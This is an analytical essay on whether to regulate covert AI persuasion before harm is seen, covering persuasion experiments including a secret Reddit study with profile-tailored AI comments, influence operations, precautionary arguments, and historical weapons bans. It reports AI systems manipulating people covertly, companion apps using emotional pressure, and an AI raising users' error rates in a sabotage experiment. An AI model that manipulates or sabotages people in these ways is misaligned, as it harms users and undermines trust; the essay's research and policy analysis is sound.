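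According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, a separate bot searched people's profiles so that the AI accounts could tailor their replies. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. They also wrote, as quoted by iAfrica, that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

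These results are weak evidence. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the University of Zurich said the results would not be published, so other researchers have no published account of how the draft compared AI and human comments. People on this forum are unusual because they have asked others to persuade them, and a delta doesn't show whether the new view lasted a week. The draft also doesn't settle whether the tailoring helped.

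Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than to AI-written text, but a larger operation would face the same obstacle. Still, the experiment shows that a small team could run AI accounts in a busy forum for months without users publicly suspecting them.

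### From a survey to an election

A ten-point shift in a survey doesn't mean that a campaign would gain ten percentage points of the vote, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale still opposes the policy. Still, in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who opposed a policy before talking with a model supported it afterwards, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with human persuaders, depending on the group. But these were answers about individual policies, given straight after the conversation.

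A campaign's biggest obstacle is probably getting voters' attention. Participants in these studies were paid, and a typical conversation in the 2026 attitude experiments lasted 14 minutes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of messages, whereas a voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign contacts 100,000 voters, 2% of them have a full conversation, and those 2,000 people move by 12.9 points, the average shift among all 100,000 is about a quarter of a point.

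Much of that would fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of AI conversation. A campaign could lose less of the effect by contacting people just before they vote.

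In most experiments the chatbot was the only one making a case, while voters in an election also hear from rival candidates, journalists and friends. Rivals could also accuse the chatbot of bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that when ChatGPT argued against economic misconceptions, it persuaded people less if they perceived it as politically biased. Accusations of bias could therefore protect voters from a partisan chatbot, but they can also make accurate information less persuasive, since ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists in that experiment.

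Selection is another problem, because survey participants agree to talk with whatever chatbot the researchers assign. Outside a study, the people most willing to talk with a candidate's chatbot are probably her supporters, and Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot had only a slight effect on people who already agreed with it. People who avoid politics may never talk with it at all.

These obstacles are much smaller for a general-purpose assistant, so we can learn little about this case from the evidence on campaigns. Hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots every week, sometimes to ask about politics, so whoever controls the assistant's instructions doesn't have to win their attention first. Users can come back many times, which might offset the decay, and they include people of every political view. Each conversation is also private, as the Daily Maverick article points out, so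 opponents may never see the claims they would need to answer.

### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Governments and campaigns already use AI to try to influence the public. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University documented the work of GoLaxy, a Chinese company, according to a commentary in the Cypriot newspaper Philenews. The company ran influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, using AI-generated content tailored to the political profiles of particular audiences.

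Hackenburg and colleagues also mention reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. Their sources include a news report on American campaign texts, a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election from the company Convos, and a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Case studies from companies that sell campaign tools call for some caution, since these companies benefit from appearing effective.

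Reports on operations such as GoLaxy's can show that someone used AI, but usually not that it changed anyone's mind. An investigator may count accounts and messages without knowing who read them or what those readers would have believed otherwise. Tailored messages are also weaker evidence of danger than they may seem, since personalisation added little in the experiments. The amount of material that AI lets a small staff produce could matter more, but its effect would also depend on people reading it.

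### How mature the capability is

AI systems' ability to change people's stated opinions through text has matured. They can outperform trained debaters, and modest extra training makes a model small enough to run on a laptop nearly as persuasive as a leading commercial model from 2024. Chatbots can also steer small purchases without most shoppers noticing, and companion apps already use emotional pressure on their customers.

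The political effects of covert AI persuasion are unproven. Experiments show that concealed instructions can make a chatbot more persuasive, but none of the studies or reported operations shows that hidden AI persuasion changed an election result. A rule against covert AI campaigning could still come before the practice is widespread, though probably not before its first use.

Researchers have hardly measured some of the situations that may matter most. The experiments mainly involved text between strangers, so they provide little evidence about spoken conversation or advice from a companion that someone has trusted for months. De Freitas and colleagues measured whether people kept chatting, but not how an app changes their emotional life. Most of these experiments also measured the effect of a single conversation, whereas someone may consult the same assistant every day for years.

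## The argument for acting before harm is seen

Someone who wants a rule against covert persuasion now has to argue from what AI systems can do, without a record of victims. The argument needs four premises:

1. Serious harm is likely enough to justify some cost.
2. The harm would be hard to notice or undo after deployment.
3. Restraint costs less before money and habits depend on the technology.
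4. Lawmakers can write a rule now that stops the harm and keeps most of the benefit.

Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. If the harm would be irreversible, for example, even a small chance of it might be enough to justify acting. But the other premises can't make up for weakness in the fourth, because a rule that doesn't stop the harm isn't worth its drawbacks, however large the danger.

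### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still steer a technology, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted on the ICRC blog). Writers on technology policy call the early lack of knowledge the information problem and the later difficulty of control the power problem.

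The ICRC post adds that participants in the 2019 talks on autonomous weapons paid much more attention to the power problem, warning that such weapons would become entrenched, than to how little anyone knew about the danger to civilians. Supporters of early rules on AI persuasion could easily make the same mistake.

Covert persuasion makes the information problem unusually hard to solve. The dangers of cars became clear as more people drove them, because crashes are hard to miss. But a chatbot could influence millions of people without causing any event that a hospital or police force would record. If lawmakers wait, the technology may become entrenched while they still don't know what it does.

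*Future-Proofing Law* (2017) describes an earlier dispute about when to regulate. In 2016 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on the "Internet of Things", household and industrial devices with network connections. Privacy advocates wanted legal limits on tracking and profiling, while IBM advised the government to "wait and see". Waiting is reasonable if harm will become visible in time, but under the second premise, harm from covert persuasion will not.

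### How much proof to require

Precautionary principles are rules for acting under this kind of uncertainty. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), a critical post, defines precaution as the view that governments should curtail or disallow innovations until their developers prove them harmless. Few people openly defend such a strict test, and the post objects that scholars who favour precaution now prefer the term "anticipatory governance". The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration has a milder version, which says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

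The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because regulation creates risks too. For example, a ban on persuasive chatbots might prevent hidden campaigning but also stop a health agency's chatbot from persuading someone to get vaccinated, so the strict principle would forbid both the chatbot and the ban. Sunstein does accept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Most of the plausible harms from covert persuasion are serious but not catastrophic, so the narrower principle gives little support for acting against them, and the case for a restriction has to rest on weighing its benefits against its harms.

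Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective rule, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations and so takes no position on whether to act early or wait.

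Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and give tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 as examples.

The tobacco example supports early action less than it first appears to. The US Surgeon General had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, so the companies were delaying action on a harm that scientists had already found. Researchers have found no comparable harm from covert AI persuasion. The paper is more useful where it proposes that the first rules should help governments find evidence. Casper and colleagues set out 15 regulatory goals for this purpose. For persuasion, a government might require companies to record the instructions they give their chatbots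 and to let outside researchers test the chatbots. These duties would help to show whether the danger is small, and they would be a fairly light burden if it is.

### Whether serious harm is likely enough

Besides the experiments on opinions, Bengio and colleagues list a sabotage experiment that supports the first premise. In it, 108 people with a $30 incentive worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents, and an AI system raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. A manager or doctor who makes a bad decision because of an AI system may do more damage than a voter whose opinion moves by a few points.

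The number of people exposed is also growing quickly. Bengio and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. Harm on this scale wouldn't require a malicious developer, because training a model on users' ratings may reward it for manipulating them.

Sceptics can reply that real influence operations have achieved little. AI companies that investigated such operations found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. People also have more reason to resist persuasion outside a laboratory, where changing their minds may have real consequences for them. This evidence, which Bengio and colleagues also report, counts against the fear that AI propaganda would soon flood public debate. It is much weaker evidence about private conversations with an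 assistant or companion, which don't appear in counts of public posts.

The first premise is more convincing for some harms than for others. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. That harm is fairly likely, though researchers still have to establish how much of it the apps cause. A hidden campaign that changes the result of a national election would be far worse but is probably much less likely. A lawmaker's case against each harm should therefore rest on that harm's own probability and severity.

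The deeper objection is that people are bad at predicting technology. Subliminal advertising, for example, alarmed lawmakers in the 1950s but never proved to have the power they feared. *Regulation of Inchoate Technologies* (2010), a law review essay, argues that governments should regulate immature technologies differently, and probably less, because less mature technologies are harder to regulate. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly criticizes the European Union's rules as the product of linear, industrial thinking about an unpredictable technology.

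This objection is weaker for text-based persuasion than for many other AI risks, because the capability already exists and the forecast is mainly about how people will use it. It is stronger for voice companions that people have used for years, because researchers have hardly studied them.

Opponents of regulation also make forecasts, especially when they say restraint is pointless because a technology is bound to arrive. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people had thought them inevitable. Such cases are easy to overlook because a technology that nobody deployed leaves little to study.

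Lawmakers can depend less on forecasts by writing rules about conduct rather than about particular technologies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of Maas's 2025 book on global AI governance, quotes his aim of making proposals "more robust" to later changes in AI, law and international politics. A rule against hiding who pays for political persuasion would still make sense if campaigns moved from text to voice, while a rule that named text chatbots or a particular training method might soon be useless.

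### Whether anyone would notice in time

The second premise follows partly from the definition of covert persuasion, since people can't complain about an influence they haven't noticed. Bengio and colleagues say that manipulation is hard to detect in practice, and that monitoring requires access to a model's outputs, which are often private. Users learned of the Reddit experiment only when the researchers told them, after it had run for months.

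Late discovery also leaves fewer remedies. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. After an election, a government can fine a campaign but will rarely rerun the vote.

The experimental evidence on how long persuasion lasts, however, counts against this premise. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, less than half of the attitude change from a single conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A one-off campaign may therefore lose much of its effect, unless it runs just before a vote or persuades someone to spend money. Influence that a system renews every day, as a companion or general assistant could, is a better example of harm that would be hard to reverse.

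People and institutions may also adapt without a new law, as firms did by investing in anti-spam technology. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that users would otherwise see 300 times as many spam emails. But people can recognise most spam when it arrives and report it, which helps the filters improve. They can't do the same when an assistant quietly favours one candidate, because they don't see it happening.

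In a 2024 commentary in Diplomatic Courier, Mark Esposito, Josh Entsminger and Terence Tse doubt that society can adapt at all. They argue that inoculating society would mean making every person immune, which they consider impossible. They also note that users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot built at MIT in the 1960s, became emotionally attached to it even though they knew it was a machine. They add that a persuasive chatbot has an advantage over a human because it risks nothing in the argument and is very unlikely to change its mind.

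This goes too far, since adaptation can help without protecting everyone. A vaccine can slow a disease without working for every patient, and a warning that halves a chatbot's effect is still useful. Bengio and colleagues report limited evidence that AI literacy helps, and they say that labelling content as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation. Newer experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that people defend themselves better when they learn what the chatbot is trying to do. Companies have little reason to volunteer that information, so this kind of adaptation probably needs a rule too.

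### What waiting does to the cost of restraint

A government can easily forbid a product that nobody sells. Once a company depends on the product for revenue, it will fight a ban, and customers who rely on the product will lose something they value. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies are starting to place sponsored content in AI conversations or use AI sales agents. Rules on hidden advertising would be easier to pass now than after chatbot developers have built their business on it.

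AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, makes the same argument about military AI. It argues that states may have a limited period in which the risks are visible but autonomous systems are not yet so embedded in military doctrine that no state can safely constrain them. The risks of covert persuasion may not be visible enough during such a period, because lawmakers find it hard to rouse concern without victims.

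Early rules can become entrenched as well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislation written in fear of a new technology protects established companies, suppresses experiments and replaces general legal principles with brittle special rules. It recommends relying on the common law, the principles judges have developed case by case, which are general enough to cover technologies those judges never imagined. This works well for a customer who knows that a chatbot has cheated them out of money, but it helps much less with covert persuasion, because a court normally needs someone to bring the case and people who don't know they were influenced are unlikely to do so.

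Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, uses the example of AI companions to argue that early regulation cuts short the period in which people learn what a new tool does, and that lawmakers are more likely to err by acting too soon than too late. It proposes limiting how long such rules last. An expiry date reduces the harm from a mistaken rule, but it also gives up some of the advantage described in the third premise, since companies and users may depend on the product by the time the legislature has to renew the rule. Lawmakers could keep more of that advantage by requiring a review on a fixed date and leaving the rule in force unless they vote to end it.

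Britain's red flag law is often cited as a warning against early regulation. It required someone to walk ahead of a mechanically powered vehicle with a red flag, which kept the vehicle to walking pace. Parliament repealed the law in 1896, and Vermont repealed a similar law, passed in 1894, the same year. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes these restrictions to an imbalance between old and new technology. Riders and carriage drivers already had the right to use the road and to go fast, so regulators imposed on the new vehicles the limits they would have liked to impose on everyone.

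A law that restricted political persuasion by chatbots but not the same conduct by human canvassers could repeat this mistake. Its supporters would need to show that chatbots add something human canvassers lack, such as the ability to hold a million private conversations at once. They could also avoid the problem by banning the concealment for both people and chatbots.

The third premise no longer fully holds for general-purpose assistants, because people already use them for work and study and withdrawing them would be very disruptive. It still applies to practices that fewer people depend on, such as secret sponsorship, invented human identities and guilt-tripping by companion apps.

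### Whether a rule can separate harm from benefit

Governments usually deal with deliberate harm by punishing it afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell see good reasons for this, because someone judging an act after the fact knows the context, while a developer who restricts what a model can do has to guess it. They therefore treat limits on capabilities as an exception, for cases where other measures fall short, misuse does great harm and the limit barely affects legitimate use. Other measures fall short against nuclear weapons, for example, because missile defences are unreliable and threatening retaliation is dangerous.

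Comparing drug discovery with fraudulent email shows how much a restriction's effect on legitimate use matters. In 2021, two researchers took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to seek them instead. Within hours, a 2015 laptop had listed more than 40,000 toxins. A developer could keep such a model on its own servers, block results above a chosen level of predicted toxicity, and approve access for scientists who need them.

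Spear phishing is email that poses as a message from someone the target trusts in order to obtain secrets. It is a closer match for covert persuasion because the text may look just like an honest marketing message. Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a developer can stop a model from writing such emails without also blocking useful text. They suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating users who make them repeatedly. For influence campaigns, they also mention controlling authentic-looking accounts, rather than AI, through identity checks or a small subscription fee.

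Their Misuse-Use Tradeoff can be written as a product of two ratios:

Tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the fraction of that harm the restriction removes divided by the fraction of that value it removes. A restriction does more good than harm if the product of the two ratios is above 1.

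Suppose that one conversation in 100 is covert persuasion and does 20 units of harm, while each ordinary conversation does one unit of good. Suppose also that a filter can tell them apart as well as an early OpenAI classifier could tell AI-written text from human text. Anderljung and Hazell report that the classifier caught 26% of the AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of the human text. In 10,000 conversations, the filter would stop 26 of the 100 harmful ones, preventing 520 units of harm, but it would also block 891 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, losing 891 units of benefit. The harm prevented is about 58% of the benefit lost. These numbers are invented, except for the classifier's accuracy, but they show how a mediocre filter can do more damage than it prevents even when each misuse does much more harm than an ordinary use does good.

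Persuasion also serves health and education, as the experiments on conspiracy theories showed. Bengio and colleagues expect that limits on manipulation will probably curtail some educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI. A tutor that encourages a bored pupil may use much the same skill as a companion that keeps a lonely customer online. The fourth premise is therefore weak for a rule that limits how persuasive a model may be. It is more plausible for a rule that limits what the operator may hide, since a tutor or doctor loses little by revealing the goal of a conversation. Disclosure would still reduce some benefits if a treatment worked less well once the patient had read the chatbot's instructions.

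### Limits on persuasion as limits on speech

Politics is mostly persuasion, so a law against persuasion could easily become a law against political speech. A charity with two employees might use a chatbot to argue for keeping a local hospital open. If the law banned persuasive chatbots, a wealthy party could still pay hundreds of canvassers, while the charity would lose its cheapest way of answering them. Voters would also lose, because they have an interest in hearing arguments regardless of who or what wrote them.

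Somebody also has to decide what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends, and that training a model to be truthful first requires a definition of truth. A government that sets those definitions could call its opponents' messages manipulative and its own messages public information. The danger is greatest in countries with weak courts, but a democracy can also elect a government that abuses powers its predecessor created in good faith.

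Supporters of a restriction can answer much of this by proposing to regulate concealment rather than opinions. A court could ask whether a campaign gave its chatbot a false identity or hid its instructions, without deciding whether the campaign was right about the hospital. An auditor could check those instructions without reading voters' conversations, which would intrude less on privacy than monitoring every reply. The same rule should bind public agencies, because exempting governments would leave out some of the actors with the strongest motives and the largest budgets.

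Concealment is sometimes justified, though. A dissident may need to hide her name to avoid prison, and a rule forcing all speakers to identify themselves would help the police find her. Lawmakers could require a chatbot to disclose its goal but not who is behind it. That would protect the dissident, but it would also let a foreign government stay anonymous as long as it admitted trying to persuade. No wording fully protects both the dissident's safety and the voter's interest in knowing who is speaking, so legislators have to decide which matters more in each setting. The conflict is much milder for hidden advertising and companion apps, where the speaker is usually a company with a product to sell.

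### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the chance of serious harm, *L* the size of that harm, *d* the share of it that lawmakers could still avoid by acting later, and *B* the benefit that people lose if lawmakers act now. Assume that the early rule works perfectly. Acting now pays when

*p* × *L* × (1 − *d*) > *B*

The left side is the average harm that waiting fails to prevent. With illustrative values of *p* = 0.1 and *L* = 100, if people would notice the harm early enough to avoid 60% of it, *d* is 0.6 and the left side is 4. If the harm is covert and people notice it late, *d* might be 0.2. The left side then doubles to 8, although the harm is no more likely and no larger. If *B* is 5, lawmakers should wait in the first case and act now in the second.

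The result also depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure well:

| Chance of serious harm (*p*) | Noticed early (*d* = 0.6) | Noticed late (*d* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 24 |

When *B* is 5, lawmakers should wait in both situations if the chance of harm, *p*, is 1%, and act in both if it is 30%. The time of discovery changes the answer only when *p* is between about 6% and 12.5%. So anyone who argues for early action purely because the harm is hidden is assuming that its probability isn't very small.

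The formula leaves out the third premise. Suppose restricting an established product after harm appears would cost 20. Waiting then adds an average cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, which raises the total in the early-discovery case from 4 to 6 and makes it worth acting now. An expiry date or a narrower rule can also change the answer by lowering *B*.

The most doubtful assumption is that the early rule works. If it stops only half the harm, and lawmakers can still deal with the rest later, the left side falls by half. In the late-discovery case, it falls from 8 to 4, which is less than the cost of 5. The result is worse if passing the first law persuades everyone that the problem is solved, so that no one deals with the rest. With early discovery, waiting would have avoided 60% of the harm and the ineffective law avoids only 50%, so acting early would be worse than waiting even if the rule cost nothing.

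The formula also treats harms and benefits as if they fell on the same people. A rule might protect voters but harm patients, or protect a country's own citizens while foreign developers ignore it. And it leaves out the chance that a later government will use the rule against its critics. Nobody has a good way to estimate that risk, though an estimate would be easy to add to *B*.

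## Weapons restricted before use, from explosive bullets to autonomous weapons

The case for acting early depends on lawmakers being able to agree on a rule before anyone is harmed. Governments have tried to do this with weapons since 1868, with mixed results. Armies have mostly obeyed the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. A ban on dropping bombs from balloons, agreed in 1899, lapsed after five years, and by 1945 bombers had destroyed whole cities.

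### Usefulness, outrage and missing victims

Whether governments restrict a weapon depends largely on how useful armies think it is and how strongly people object to it on moral grounds. In a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, Morton William Royse argued that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to accept limits on it. This is a good rule of thumb, but it omits rivalry. A government that expects a new weapon to help its enemies more than itself has a selfish reason to support a ban, especially if the weapon looks powerful.

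An unused weapon is harder to object to on moral grounds because it has no victims. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates discussed a ban on shells that would spread poison gas. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate, argued that nobody could yet prove such shells cruel, since nobody had developed them. In the First World War, gas blinded and killed soldiers on both sides.

An unused weapon has no victims whose suffering would shock the public, so campaigners have to create that shock another way. They usually compare the weapon to something people already condemn, which the political scientist Richard Price calls "grafting". The comparison has to be alarming enough to get attention, but opponents can dismiss an exaggerated one as scaremongering. Critics of covert AI persuasion also have no visible victims to point to.

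### Explosive bullets

The first exploding bullets were meant to blow up ammunition wagons and went off only against hard surfaces. By 1867 some versions also exploded on softer surfaces, including the human body, where the gas and casing fragments caused terrible wounds. Governments discussing these bullets therefore understood their effects fairly well, although few soldiers had been hit.

The Russian government offered to give up these bullets if others did the same, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. Its motives were probably mixed. Russia had suffered about 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, and it may also have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the bullets widely.

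The St Petersburg Declaration forbade explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The weight limit exempted artillery shells and gave armies a simple way to tell which projectiles were forbidden. The declaration bound its 19 parties, almost all of them European, only in wars with each other. Britain had insisted on this clause because it relied on advanced weapons to make up for its small army, and the clause left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies.

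States have hardly challenged the ban on explosive bullets since, even though the bullets had some military value. But the declaration didn't cover other bullets that caused similar wounds. In the late 1890s, British soldiers complained that their new rifles made small wounds that often failed to stop an enemy. A factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making bullets that expanded on entering the body. The soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also tended to spread out on impact, as Finabel (2026), a European centre for cooperation between armies, points out.

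Members of Parliament asked in 1898 whether the dum-dum bullet broke the 1868 declaration. The government correctly answered that the bullet did not explode, but found it much harder to deny that using it went against the declaration's spirit. At The Hague the following year, the British delegate Sir John Ardagh argued that a wounded European would stop fighting, while a "savage" would keep advancing. Other delegations were unpersuaded and approved a declaration against expanding bullets. Some supported it because they expected it to handicap Britain more than themselves.

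Britain accepted the ban by 1907, largely because using the bullets had begun to damage its reputation, though some of its officers still wanted them. Both bullet rules later became customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US military still reviews the legality of every new bullet before adopting it.

The two bans are good evidence that an early rule can spread to related weapons, but only the first was clearly pre-emptive. British troops were already using expanding bullets when the delegates met at The Hague, so they could discuss actual wounds as well as the earlier ban.

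### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, balloonists could drop explosives but had little control over where the bombs landed. The inaccuracy worried the delegates at The Hague, and some officers had long felt that attacking from the air was dishonourable. When France disbanded its military balloon corps a century earlier, Napoleon reportedly thought balloons ungentlemanly as well as impractical.

The delegates banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for only five years. They expected airships to become more accurate, which would weaken the main objection. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and several others ratified the ban, but Britain refused. Its commander-in-chief, Lord Wolseley, had encouraged the armed forces to look into bombing from balloons, arguing that better weapons could make up for smaller numbers.

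When the states met again in 1907, the ban's supporters and opponents had largely switched positions. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed an extension. Britain now supported one, because aircraft threatened its naval advantage. A second declaration extended the ban, but too few of the leading powers ratified it for the extension to matter. The conference also added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, to cover attacks from the air. But a city with troops or guns could count as defended and so fall outside the rule.

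An Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. European governments also bombed rebels in their colonies, where they felt less moral pressure to hold back.

In the early 1930s, the US government proposed at a disarmament conference that all countries abolish their bombers. The conference rejected the plan, partly because a country could give up its bombers and still use civil aircraft for bombing. This is the closest of the historical cases to the dual-use problem in AI. A ban on bombers would have needed some control over airliners, which many more people wanted and which became more useful every year.

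The five-year limit probably made the balloon ban easier to accept in 1899, but the ban expired just as the technology was becoming valuable. A permanent ban might have been harder to abandon, but fewer governments might have ratified it, and those that did might not have kept to it in 1914.

### Lasers that blind

At an international Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a rule against using lasers on people. Soldiers already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), who was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few governments with an interest in laser weapons opposed the proposal and that most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC took up the cause and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991.

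Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, and that a laser could be aimed at one soldier without endangering civilians. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but doubted that it could limit how badly soldiers may injure each other. At their third meeting, the experts therefore compared blindness with other battle injuries and looked at its psychological effects. Supporters of a ban also observed that many countries still executed criminals, but none still blinded them as punishment.

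In September 1994, the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 … Lasers 1990s?* The cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. This was a clear case of constructed shock, since the brochure used the victims of an old weapon to make people imagine those of a new one. The comparison was fair in one respect, because both weapons could blind soldiers permanently. But it didn't show that armies would use lasers on the scale of gas, and it was probably persuasive in large part because states had already banned gas.

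The campaign also needed a forum where states could make law. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) allows its members to add protocols on particular weapons, and its members were preparing a review conference to strengthen the rules on landmines. Sweden pressed them to leave room for other proposals. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol, and the United States was the only country that opposed any such protocol. Its opposition could block the protocol because the conference seemed likely to require consensus.

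Two products then made the danger easier to believe. In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to jam enemy sights, but it could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says these plans helped the campaign because officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future could now see them for sale.

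In May 1995, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and the Defense Department began a high-level review. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Perry announced that the department prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and supported negotiations on a ban. In early October, the Army received orders to stop its rifle-mounted laser programme. The conference adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons on 13 October.

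### What the laser protocol forbids

Article 1 bans the use of any laser weapon "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if the weapon has other combat functions. The ban covers damage to the naked eye and to eyes behind glasses or contact lenses.

The clause about other functions settled a disagreement over the word "specifically". The American delegation thought the word covered any weapon with blinding among its functions. The French took it to mean a weapon with no other function, and the British preferred "primarily". Under the French reading, a manufacturer could have avoided the ban by adding a second function to a blinding laser, such as disabling enemy cameras. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American meaning into the text.

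Article 1 also forbids states to transfer blinding lasers, an addition that Austria won late in the talks. The protocol doesn't forbid states to make or store them. Ten states wanted a ban on making them, but four objected that it would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive.

Article 2 requires states using lasers for other purposes to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people, including training their soldiers. The original draft would have forbidden using lasers against eyesight. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry about victims of blinding rather than possible defendants. The compromise placed the duty on states instead of individual soldiers.

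Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of a legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. This could be a large loophole. Doswald-Beck gives the example of a laser aimed at binoculars, which would blind the user without damaging the binoculars, and argues that nobody could reasonably call such an injury incidental. Her reading fits the protocol's purpose, but the article doesn't mention binoculars, and states wrote the exemption because some of them wanted to keep lasers for use against optics.

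Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, and sets a threshold of 20/200 vision. Someone below that level can't see at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. A specialist told the delegates that this scale measures the kind of blurred vision that cataracts cause, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the rule. The computation threshold in the EU's AI Act is a similar compromise.

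The protocol has no inspections and no complaints procedure. Austria proposed a duty to consult about problems, and India strongly supported it, but the delegates ran out of time.

### Whether the laser ban mattered

According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, 110 states had ratified the protocol by July 2024. Doswald-Beck reported in 1996 that the Americans had cancelled their rifle-mounted laser, that Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its product, and that she knew of no similar programmes elsewhere. She was writing within a year of the agreement, too early to show how well the ban would last, and for an organisation that had campaigned for it. But since then, armies have not adopted lasers for blinding soldiers as a regular weapon.

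Sceptics reply that governments hardly wanted the blinding lasers they gave up. In his announcement, Perry called lasers absolutely vital to the American military and listed the uses it would keep, including targeting and communication. The negotiators spent much of their time protecting those uses. An army can also stop an enemy soldier by shooting him, so a weapon that only blinds adds little.

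The sceptics are probably right about why agreement was possible, but the ban still seems to have had an effect. The US Army had developed its laser and planned to buy it, and the Pentagon opposed a protocol until a few weeks before the conference. Armies sometimes buy weapons of limited value, and experts had warned that these would spread easily because they were small. The ban seems to have stopped a market in them at a time when doing so required little sacrifice. It is much weaker evidence about whether governments would give up something they considered essential.

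Doswald-Beck describes the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had used on the battlefield. But she notes that British warships carried a laser called the Laser Dazzle Sight in the early 1980s. Britain later withdrew it. The protocol therefore came after at least one blinding laser had entered service, though before such weapons were common.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

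An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous if the pilot makes those decisions. Some autonomous weapons work without AI.

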